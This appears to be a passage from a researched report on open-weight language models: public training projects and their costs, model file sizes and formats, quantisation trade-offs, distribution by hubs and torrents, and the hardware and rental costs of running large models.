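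Some of the gap came from design choices. BLOOM was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter, a tenth of what a later rule of thumb recommends. By that rule, the same compute would have been better spent on a model with about 57 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The team also ruled out a mixture-of-experts model because it knew of no widely used software for training one at scale on its kind of chips. Company researchers faced some of the same unknowns, but they could pay engineers to write new software.

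### More recent projects

Current projects outside the big companies mostly rely on a paid core team at one or a few institutions.

| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Compute, in FLOP | Share of GPT-4's compute | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer | 1.1 million | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2% | Hugging Face, with working groups |
| Apertus 70B | up to 4,096 GH200s in a Swiss public supercomputer | about 6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | 31% | three leads from two universities |
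| Olmo 3 32B | 1,024 H100s | 1.4 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5% | Ai2, a research institute |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | H200s | 2.0–2.3 million (estimate) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 11% | two leaders at a university institute |

Apertus is the largest of these by compute. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, which granted the chip time. People from seven other institutions also took part. The training run used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's and would have cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour.

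That compute didn't bring Apertus to the frontier. When the team released it in September 2025, it handled only text, and its developers listed step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning with automatic checking as future work. By then, the leading companies had been training reasoning models for about a year. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim results close to the best among fully open models on multilingual tests, but they don't claim parity with closed ones. Their aims also differed from a company's. They trained on text in 1,811 languages, devoted about 40% of the training text to languages other than English, and left out websites whose owners objected.

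Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo models with support from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Because one institute runs the project, it doesn't need to negotiate each decision with partners. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, with 1,024 H100s reserved throughout. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists the cost as about $2.75 million, or $2 per reserved chip-hour.

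These 56 days include delays, such as at least one day lost to instability during the final reinforcement learning, which took about five days. They don't include the research that led to the recipe. After the release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which its developers call the best fully open model of its size. That claim doesn't cover larger models or models that aren't fully open.

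Marin, another open project, conducts its whole research process in public from the first day, according to Linåker and colleagues. As in open-source software, outsiders can propose changes and review one another's work on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code. They can also learn from failed experiments, which most developers never publish. This openness addresses the shortage of expertise, but it doesn't provide the chips for a large run.

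K2-Horizon, released in November 2026, came closer to the frontier. In the K2 Team's tests, its largest model ranked first or second on most coding and agent tasks against four open-weight models released around the same time. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of using software tools, but it was weaker on expert-level science. OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months between the best open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index. K2-Horizon was probably more than four months behind the best closed models, because the K2 Team didn't claim to match the best open-weight models in every area.

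### What holds these projects back

Public supercomputers serve many research groups in turn, while a large training run needs thousands of chips for months. For Apertus, the Swiss centre reserved a section of its machine, kept spare servers in it and raised the time limit for each job to 48 hours. Each job queued the next one, then saved a checkpoint a few minutes before its time ran out. The run used up to 38% of the machine's 10,752 chips, and other researchers couldn't use those chips in the meantime.

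The team estimates that training Apertus again, with everything already working, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Those chips could provide the 6 million chip-hours needed for training in 61 days, so the estimate leaves about a third of the time for failures, restarts and other overhead. The real run took longer because the engineers first had to make the machine suitable for it. They found a driver bug that overloaded some of the processors, a fault in the Linux operating system that crashed servers, and mismatched network software that slowed communication between chips. Slow storage also delayed the run until they moved the data to faster drives. A language-model researcher usually can't fix such problems alone, and the team needed help from the centre's engineers and equipment makers.

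Data rights restrict public projects more than they seem to have restricted many companies. The Apertus team took text that others had collected years earlier and removed any from websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025. It also excluded data with unsuitable licences and used a training method designed to stop the model from reciting its training text. Two of the project's twelve advisers came from a law firm. Projects can't always fill the gaps with shared data. Developers told Linåker and colleagues that good datasets take so much work that their owners often don't share them.

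Partners also have to agree on what to build. OpenGPT-X, a project of ten German research centres, universities and companies, settled this in a grant agreement that assigned tasks to each partner, such as evaluation to TU Dresden. This avoids frequent meetings, but a grant-funded project can take years to produce a model. One of the project's founders told interviewers that he had helped start the proposal in 2021 to build an open version of GPT-3. The project's Teuken-7B model, which has 7 billion parameters and covers all 24 official languages of the European Union, appeared in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4. Training it took 800,000 chip-hours of public computing.

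AI Singapore, which makes models for Southeast Asian languages, needs contracts for most outside contributions because a university hosts it. It has saved compute by building on models that companies released. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 76,000 chip-hours for AI Singapore's version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about one eightieth of what Apertus took.

### Is money the only barrier?

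More money would ease most of these problems. A project could use it to rent a cluster for three months, hire engineers away from companies and pay for data licences. BigScience's volunteers themselves asked for more funding.

The price of chips doesn't explain why so few institutions train large models. Olmo 3's chip time cost less than $3 million at rental prices, which many governments and universities could afford. Staff may well cost more than chips. Employing K2-Horizon's 77 core contributors full-time for a year would cost about $25 million at the median pay Cottier and colleagues assume for AI company staff. The largest model's final run cost an estimated $4 million to $5 million. The actual staff cost may be lower, because some contributors probably worked part-time and a university may pay less. Experiments and the other five models also add to the computing cost.

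Turning money into a working team also takes time. BigScience already had its chips, but its organisers decided against setting up a legal entity that could raise funds and hire staff, partly because the training dates left too little time. A country with only a few experienced engineers can try to recruit from abroad, but it must compete with companies that can offer higher pay and more chips. A public consortium that promises to respect website owners' wishes has to keep that promise however much money it has, though it can buy licences from owners who are willing to sell.

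At the frontier, money is a much harder limit. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, roughly 400 times what it would cost to rent the computing for Apertus's run. Even with excellent engineers, free data and no disagreements, a consortium would need funding on that scale to run as many experiments as OpenAI.

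## How large is a trained model, and can it be a single file?

A trained model small enough for a phone takes up about 2 gigabytes, and one of the largest that anyone can download takes up about 1.6 terabytes. A model can be a single file, and small ones often are, but developers publish large ones as a folder with dozens of files.

### Working out the size

The weights take up nearly all of the space, so a model's size depends on the number of weights and their precision:

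size in bytes ≈ total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

For the largest K2-Horizon model, which uses 16 bits per weight:

(379.2 × 10^9) × 16 ÷ 8 ≈ 758 × 10^9 bytes

*K2-Horizon* lists the same 758 gigabytes for the published files. Some programs show this as 706 gibibytes (GiB), a unit of 2^30 bytes that is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

The formula needs the full parameter count, which a model's name doesn't always give. K2-Horizon 7B has 6.9 billion weights in its layers and another 2.1 billion in the two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Each table has 4,096 numbers for each of the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary. The model therefore takes up 18 gigabytes, instead of the 14 that 7 billion parameters would. In the largest model, the tables account for less than 1% of the weights.

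The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weight model. Software developer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

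Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* identifies the format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scale for every block of 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot AI uses MXFP4 for the experts, which hold about 97% of the weights, and keeps the rest at 16 bits, so the average is about 4.5 bits per weight.

File size depends heavily on the precision of the weights. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the company's previous generation, Kimi K2, at 959 gigabytes for 1 trillion parameters, or about 8 bits per weight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many weights but takes up 1.6 times as much space. DeepSeek also uses 4 bits for the experts of V4-Pro, and 8 bits for most of its other weights.

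| Model | Total parameters | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B, for phones | 1.08 billion | 16 | 2.2 GB |
| K2-Horizon 7B, for laptops | 9.0 billion | 16 | 18 GB |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 37.4 billion | 16 | 75 GB |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 16 | 758 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | mostly 4 | about 0.9 TB (estimate) |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | about 8 | 0.96 TB |
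| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 4.5 | 1.56 TB |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | 16 (assumed) | 3.6 TB (estimate) |

### How large is GPT-4?

The unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from the same leak as GPT-4's chip count. The number of bits used to store each weight is also unknown. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of that size would take up about 1 terabyte, compared with 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits.

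Outsiders can't count a closed model's weights, but they can test how much it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from the capital of Norway to the founding years of obscure museums. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but it can't work out when a museum opened, so that fact has to be stored in its weights. Earlier studies that Li cites found that models can store only about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter.

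Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open-weight models whose sizes are public:

share of correct answers ≈ 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions) + 0.242

In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did. The method therefore estimates the count that determines file size.

GPT-4 answered 68.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters. Li's estimates have a 90% range of about 3.2 times in either direction, which for GPT-4 is about 200 billion to 2 trillion. The leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is just inside this range, but a typical model of that size would have answered about 76% correctly. This is mild evidence that the leaked figure is too high, but it is far too weak to refute it.

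The estimates are less reliable for recent models. A refusal gets the same score as missing knowledge, so models that often refuse look smaller than they are. Li's estimate falls from 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 to 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. Above 1 trillion parameters, the line is also based on very few models of known size. For GPT-5.5, Li estimates 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion. The precision of its weights is also unknown, so they could take up from under 1 terabyte to 30 terabytes.

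### Why large models come in pieces

A copy of Kimi K3's repository on Hugging Face has 118 files. The weights are split across 96 of them, called shards. Most shards are about 17 gigabytes.

One reason to split a model into several files is that hosting services limit file size. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives a hard limit of 500 gigabytes, which is too small for the largest K2-Horizon model at 16 bits. The company seems to make exceptions, since *Xet*, a page about its storage system, mentions "a few TB-scale files". The software site GitHub has much lower limits, even with its system for large files. Its *About Git Large File Storage* gives a maximum of 2 gigabytes per file for Free and Pro accounts and 4 gigabytes for Team accounts. The phone-sized K2-Horizon model is 2.2 gigabytes, too big for a Free account.

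Shards also make downloads more reliable. If the connection fails near the end of a single very large file, the user may have to download the whole file again. Splitting the model into shards limits the loss to part of one shard. Hugging Face says very large files also download more slowly because its delivery network doesn't keep temporary copies of them.

Splitting also helps when a server loads the model, because the server can read several shards at once and each chip needs only its own part of the weights. A small index lists which shard contains which weights. For Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, which has 64 shards, the index is 23.6 megabytes.

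The number of shards is arbitrary. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a Hugging Face page by the user qtum, offers two compressed versions of Kimi K3, one of 540 GiB in 34 shards and the other of 503 GiB in 11. A single shard is useless by itself because every token has to pass through all the layers. But the user doesn't have to reassemble the shards, because the software can find the rest from the name of the first.

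### File formats

Kimi K3's shards are in the safetensors format. A safetensors file begins with a list that gives the name, shape, precision and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The file contains no program instructions, so opening it can't run hidden code.

Files in the older pickle format can run code when loaded. Pickle is a general way to save data in the programming language Python, and developers long used it for model weights. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other Python functions. An attacker can therefore make a model file that installs malicious software or steals passwords when someone loads it. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used training software, block most such instructions by default.

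Safetensors protects only against code hidden in the weights. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* includes instructions for loading the model with Transformers, a common software library. These instructions switch on an option that runs Python code supplied with the model, so anyone who follows them has to trust whoever published that code.

GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file combines a model's weights, settings and vocabulary. The K2 Team offers five of its six models in this format, with a choice of precisions. At about 5 bits per weight, the 7B model is a single file of roughly 6 gigabytes, which llama.cpp and applications such as Ollama and LM Studio can open directly.

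GGUF files can also contain misleading or private information. The conversion tool in llama.cpp copies some descriptions from the original file, so a new version may credit someone who had no part in making it. The tool also records where the file's creator stored some of their data, which can reveal folder names on a private server. The Hugging Face user recommends checking for both problems before publishing a file.

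Mozilla's llamafile format packs a model and llama.cpp, the program that runs it, into one file that works on Windows, macOS and Linux without installation. On Windows, program files can't run if they are larger than 4 gigabytes, so a bigger model needs a separate file for its weights. Because a llamafile is a program, opening one from a stranger carries the usual risks of running unknown software.

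Any current open-weight model could in principle be a single file. ext4, the usual Linux file system, allows files of up to 16 tebibytes, more than ten times the size of Kimi K3. Models that run on a phone or laptop normally do come as a single file, but large models come as a folder of files. The smaller of the two compressed versions of Kimi K3 above still takes up 540 gigabytes, slightly over Hugging Face's limit for a single file.

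### What quantisation loses

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so quantised weights share scales in small groups. In NVFP4, the 4-bit format that the K2 Team uses, the available values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, and every 16 weights share a scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.06 and the scale is 0.01. A weight of 0.023 becomes 2.3 on this scale, which rounds to 2, so the model uses 0.020. A weight of 0.002 becomes zero.

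The largest K2-Horizon model loses very little accuracy this way. Its average on seven tests was 91.7% at 16 bits, 91.8% at 8 bits and 91.2% at 4 bits. The files shrink from 758 gigabytes to 391 at 8 bits and 230 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version takes up 30% of the original space instead of 25%, partly because the scales take up space and partly because the K2 Team rounded only the experts, which hold 97% of the weights. Rounding nearly all the other weights to 8 bits saved only 6 GiB more and lowered the scores.

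The small loss at 4 bits may not come from rounding the weights. The released 4-bit version also rounds the intermediate results of the calculation to 4 bits, to run faster on newer Nvidia chips. It scored 0.74 points below the original on three of the tests. The loss disappeared when the weights stayed at 4 bits but the intermediate results used 8 or 16 bits. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so differences of less than a point may be chance.

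Smaller models suffer more. The K2 Team measured these averages, in per cent, for its GGUF files:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | About 5 bits | About 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| 7B | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| 3.7B | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| 0.9B | 58.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 53.5 |

At about 4 bits, the 32B model does as well as the original, but the two smallest models, for which saving space matters most, lose 5 to 7 points. The tests all use fairly short texts, so they don't show whether quantisation does more harm on very long ones.

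A small average loss can also hide a larger loss on one kind of task. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a large Korean model on eleven tasks. The 4-bit version saved 276 gigabytes and scored 0.76 points lower on average, but about 2.5 points lower on each of the two tests with the most arithmetic.

Kimi K3 has no 16-bit original to compare with. Moonshot AI rounded the weights to 4 bits during post-training so that the training could compensate for the rounding. Converting the files to 16 bits would increase their size to 5.6 terabytes without improving the model's answers.

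Other people have compressed Kimi K3 further. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models, published measurements of several versions in Unsloth's *Kimi K3*:

| Version | Size | Same first choice as the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 1,560 GB | 100% | 1.46 |
| "2-bit", larger | 861 GB | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| "2-bit", smaller | 711 GB | 84.1% | 2.13 |
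| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 78.9% | 2.58 |

The third column shows how often the compressed model and the original rank the same next token as most likely. Perplexity measures prediction error. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a perfect score would be 1. The names are approximate, since the "1-bit" version averages about 1.7 bits per weight.

In the third column, which Unsloth calls "accuracy", a score of 79% means that the model's first choice of token differs from the original's about one time in five, not that the model gets 79% of questions right. Often the two tokens will be equally good. In a long calculation or program, though, one wrong token can spoil everything after it, and these measurements don't show how often that happens.

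The Hugging Face user tested Unsloth's "1-bit" version on a standard collection of Wikipedia text and found a similar pattern, with perplexity rising from 1.35 to 1.88. Both figures are suspiciously low, given that the K2 Team's 36B model has a perplexity of 11.4 on text from the same collection. The methods may differ, but Kimi K3 had probably seen much of this text in training, so the test may mostly show how well compression preserves memorised passages.

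This kind of rounding has a limit. The same user tried a format with 1.125 bits per weight, which keeps only the sign of each weight and one scale for every 128 weights. Perplexity rose to about 500,000, which is worse than random guessing, since Kimi K3's vocabulary has only about 160,000 tokens. Formats this small are meant for models trained with them from the start.

To get below 512 GiB, the user removed whole experts instead. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in most layers and uses them very unevenly. On a sample of text, the router in one layer selected the least-used expert 52 times and the most-used one 57,948 times. Removing the 64 least important experts from each of these layers raised perplexity from 1.92 to 1.96, a difference within the margin of error. But the sample was mostly code, English and Chinese, so an expert that seemed unimportant might matter for another language, and a test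 on English text wouldn't show the loss.

### What else a user needs

The weights don't work without a few much smaller items, which usually come in the same folder:

- The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one its number in the vocabulary. With the wrong tokenizer, the numbers refer to the wrong words and the model produces nonsense. The main tokenizer file of Kimi K2.7 Code is 2.8 megabytes.
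- The configuration gives the number of layers, their width, the number of experts and similar settings. Kimi K3's configuration file is 7 kilobytes.
- The chat template marks where each message in a conversation begins and who wrote it. Kimi K3's repository includes a 23-kilobyte Python script for encoding messages, and DeepSeek supplies scripts for V4 instead of a standard template.
- The running code carries out the calculations. Existing programs can run models with a familiar design, but a new design needs new code. When Kimi K3 came out, users of llama.cpp needed a modified version of the program.

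A mistake in one of the small files can make a good model give poor answers. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on conversations that included the model's earlier reasoning, so software that uses it has to send that reasoning back with every new message. A program that sends back only the visible answers gives the model a kind of conversation it was not trained on.

### What the weights leave out

A checkpoint for resuming training, which includes the optimiser's data, is much larger than the released weights. It takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.6 terabytes for the largest K2-Horizon model, six times the size of that model's released weights. Without the optimiser's data, people can still fine-tune a model, because the optimiser can start afresh, but they can't continue the original run exactly where it stopped.

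The K2 Team's published training data is 21.6 terabytes, 28 times the size of its largest model. At the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that Li cites, that model could store roughly 95 to 190 gigabytes of facts, less than 1% of the size of the data. A model can reproduce some passages, especially ones that appear many times in its training data, but nobody can recover the full training data from its weights because they can't store that much.

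Post-training changes the weights, so a downloaded model keeps its conversational manner and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. On tests of general harmful requests, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing, and the smallest scored 0.873. The weights don't include any separate filters a company uses to check questions and answers, or its systems for spotting misuse.

They also don't include the tools around a commercial chatbot, such as web search and a place to run code. These can make a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, tools raised Kimi K3's score from 43.5% to 56.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 37.7% to 48.2%. The program that connects a model to its tools may matter less. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot AI's own program and 67.3% with another.

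Some commercial products also use more than one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model for safety reasons. Moonshot AI reports that this happened on 35% of the tasks when it ran the coding test SWE-Marathon. A copy of Fable 5's weights alone would therefore behave differently from the service customers use.

A model's weights also stay the same while people use it. When a chatbot remembers something from last week, the software around it has typically saved a note and added it to the text the model reads. A copy of the weights would include none of those notes.

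## What does it take to copy a model and run it?

Copying even the largest open-weight model takes a few hours on a fast connection and a pocket-sized drive. Running a model takes enough fast memory to hold all its weights at once. An ordinary laptop has enough for a model better than GPT-4. Meta's largest open model needs about $45,000 of desktop computers, and Kimi K3 needs close to $300,000 of chips.

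### How long a copy takes

The time depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection:

transfer time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

For Kimi K3 at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good home fibre line:

(1.56 × 10^12) × 8 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 12,500 seconds ≈ 3.5 hours

| Model | Size | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 7B, about 5 bits | 6 GB | 8 minutes | 48 seconds | 5 seconds |
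| Muse Spark Open, 4 bits | 493 GB | 11 hours | 66 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

Real downloads take somewhat longer, because the connection and the server seldom sustain full speed for hours. Kimi K3 fits on a 2-terabyte drive, and portable hard drives of that size sold for under $100 in 2025. Copying it between two solid-state drives at 1 gigabyte per second takes 26 minutes.

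The copy is exact. Users can check this by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and comparing it with the one the developer published. Anyone who gained access to a closed model's files could copy them just as quickly, so its developer has to protect the servers that hold them.

### Hubs, mirrors and torrents

Most people download models from a hub, a website that stores models for anyone to download. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four places to get the 816-billion-parameter model the company released on 15 October: Hugging Face and services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hub can ask users to accept a licence first, and it can take a model down.

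A mirror is a second copy on another site. Users in mainland China often can't reach Hugging Face, for example, so many developers also upload their models to ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba.

Torrents need no central site. The software cuts the files into small pieces and calculates a checksum for each. A short line of text, called a magnet link, identifies the whole collection. When someone opens the link, their software finds other people who have some of the pieces, downloads from many of them at once, and shares pieces with others while it downloads. It uses the checksums to detect altered pieces.

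This also spreads the uploading among the recipients. Someone with a 1-gigabit line would need two weeks to send Kimi K3 separately to 100 people. With a torrent, the sender could upload each piece once and let the recipients copy the pieces from each other, so with equally fast lines they could all finish in not much more than 3.5 hours. But a torrent stops working once nobody shares it.

### The LLaMA leak

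Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of them on the message board 4chan, and another person proposed adding the torrent link to the download instructions on Meta's GitHub page. The four models take up about 235 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which takes about half an hour to download on a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

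Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, which removed public copies but not those on private computers. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp, and within days people were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The French company Mistral AI used the same channel on purpose. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a magnet link on the social network X, and released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model of about 90 gigabytes, the same way in December. The next month, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a model that the company had not released.

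Neither company could recall a model once strangers had copies. Takedowns make a leaked model harder to find, and the threat of legal action can keep established companies from using it, but one person with a copy can put it back online. Developers have had more success making old models obsolete. Few people still want LLaMA, because its successors are better and just as easy to get.

### Why the weights must sit in fast memory

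A model answers in two stages. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that the software first reads the prompt, at a speed limited by the chip's arithmetic. The chip can process thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. It also saves intermediate results for every token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In the second stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch all the active weights again, and it usually spends more time waiting for them than calculating.

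The two stages strain different parts of a computer. EXO Labs, which makes software for linking computers, therefore used an Nvidia DGX Spark to process the prompt and a connected Mac Studio to generate the answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a long prompt, the pair worked 2.8 times as fast as the Mac Studio alone.

For the second stage, memory speed sets a ceiling:

maximum tokens per second = memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

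Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) gives the figures for Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and takes up about 493 gigabytes at 4 bits. That is about 0.60 bytes per parameter, including the scales. Apple's M5 Ultra chip reads memory at 1.2 terabytes per second:

(42 × 10^9) × 0.60 ≈ 25 × 10^9 bytes per token

(1.2 × 10^12) ÷ (25 × 10^9) ≈ 47 tokens per second

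If the model were dense, the chip would have to read all 493 gigabytes for every token, and the ceiling would be 2.4 tokens per second. The mixture-of-experts design raises that ceiling twentyfold, but it saves no memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. A fast solid-state drive delivers about 7 gigabytes per second, so fetching 25 gigabytes from it would take nearly four seconds per token. Some programs keep rarely used experts in slower memory, which makes them slower.

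The ceiling of 47 is probably too high. Four-bit weights take about 4.5 bits each in this format, including their scales, so the model would take 459 gigabytes if all its weights were stored this way. If the other 34 gigabytes come from keeping some weights at 16 bits, and every token uses those weights, the chip reads about 58 gigabytes per token and the ceiling falls to 21.

### On a laptop

Apple tested models on a MacBook Pro with 24 gigabytes of memory, including a dense model with 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active. At 4.5 bits per weight, the dense model takes up 8 gigabytes and the mixture-of-experts model 17. The laptop's M5 chip reads memory at 153 gigabytes per second, which limits the dense model to about 19 tokens per second and the mixture-of-experts model to about 90. A mixture of experts is therefore the better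 choice for a laptop with enough memory to hold it.

Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which scores well above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, has nearly the same proportions as the second model. At this precision it would need about 20 gigabytes of memory, which is tight on the 24-gigabyte laptop but comfortable on one with 32. Developers now also make models specifically for such machines. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes one from Meta that runs on MacBook Pros, the Mac mini or a single Nvidia gaming card.

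### On two desktop computers

Muse Spark Open doesn't quite fit on one Mac Studio, Apple's most powerful desktop computer, because the weights would leave only 19 of the machine's 512 gigabytes for everything else. Two machines can hold it as a pipeline, with half the layers on each.

Meta writes that the pair behave like one supercomputer with a terabyte of memory. A single user gets the combined memory but not the combined speed if the machines run as a pipeline, because one waits while the other works. Tensor parallelism keeps both busy by splitting every layer between them, but they then exchange data so often that the delay on the cable slows them down. Apple measured over 36 tokens per second on four Mac Studios, which is faster than people read. The upper limit for four is between 83 and 189 tokens per second, depending on how many weights are stored at 16 bits, so exchanging data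 and other work take up more than half the time.

The 512-gigabyte Mac Studio went on sale on 28 October at $22,299, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026), so a pair costs $44,598. Four 256-gigabyte machines would hold as much and read it twice as fast for about $49,000, based on the price of $12,300 each in Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*. In November, buyers had to wait 13 to 15 weeks for delivery.

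Hardware for running models at home has become more expensive. Upgrading a Mac Studio from its base memory to 512 gigabytes costs $15,500, about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same upgrade did in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. In December 2025, Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reported 25 tokens per second for Kimi K2 on four Mac Studios with the previous chip. A year later, a similar amount of money buys a similar speed on a model of similar size. Home users' gains since then have come mostly from better models.

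Memory speed is also an imperfect guide for choosing a machine. When Tom's Hardware ran a 120-billion-parameter model, a Mac Studio generated text 1.5 times as fast as a computer with Nvidia's GB10 chip, a smaller lead than its faster memory would suggest.

### On a server

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters according to NVIDIA (2026), is too big for two Mac Studios. vLLM is a program for serving models, and its setup guide for the model lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and several machines for real traffic. Together, eight of these chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. In *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, the journalist 张 (2026) puts the minimum cost of running Kimi K3 at 2 million yuan, a little under $300,000.

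Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more chips. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) calculates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that 64 chips would cost over 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's wiring can supply. Two Mac Studios draw at most about 0.6 kilowatts.

Renting hardware lowers the upfront cost. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour on 32 H100 chips across four machines. H100s are older chips that aren't on vLLM's list of supported hardware, but the model was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started. Running the machines all month would cost about $47,000, slightly more than buying two Mac Studios.

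vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for each user on 16 GB300 chips, or up to 370 with speculative decoding, where a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the chips produce several tokens from a single read of the large model's weights.

| Model | Hardware | Weights | Hardware price | Tokens per second |
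|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B, 3B active | laptop, 24 GB | 17 GB | about $2,000 in 2025 | at most 90 (calculated) |
| Muse Spark Open | two Mac Studios | 493 GB | $44,598 | at most 21–47 (calculated); over 36 measured on four |
| Kimi K3 | at least 8 data centre chips | 1,560 GB | just under $300,000 | 118 per user, measured on 16 chips |

### Why most people rent

Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. To match that price, someone renting Hyperstack's machines at $64 an hour would have to generate 4.3 million tokens an hour, or about 1,200 per second, continuously. A single user receiving 118 tokens per second without a break would use only about a tenth of that.

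Hosting companies reach such volumes by batching, which means calculating the next token for many users at once. The chips fetch a weight from memory and apply it to every user's text before fetching the next, so one read serves the whole batch. A mixture-of-experts model needs more users to benefit as much, because different users need different experts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token in most layers. If the router chose them evenly, 100 users would together need about 84% of the experts, 47 times as many as one user, so the chips would read about half as much expert data per token as they would for one user. With 1,000 users, the chips would read every expert, but only about one eighteenth as much data per token as for one user. Each user's KV cache also takes up memory. Serving a large model cheaply therefore takes many chips and a steady supply of customers, so this approach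 doesn't help someone who wants one private copy.

Owning the hardware can still save a heavy user money. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of two Mac Studios buys about 3 billion tokens, which would take more than two and a half years to generate at 36 per second. This comparison is rough because it uses one model's price and another's speed, and it leaves out what hosting companies charge for input. Agents read far more text than they write, so the machines would pay for themselves sooner when running agents. People with confidential data or no reliable connection may want their own copy even if it costs more.

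No one can count how many people run models privately, but the hosted market is large. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, had open weights in August 2026. Seven hosting services, including OpenRouter, offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as an obstacle to using open models, and 23% named the difficulty of deploying them.

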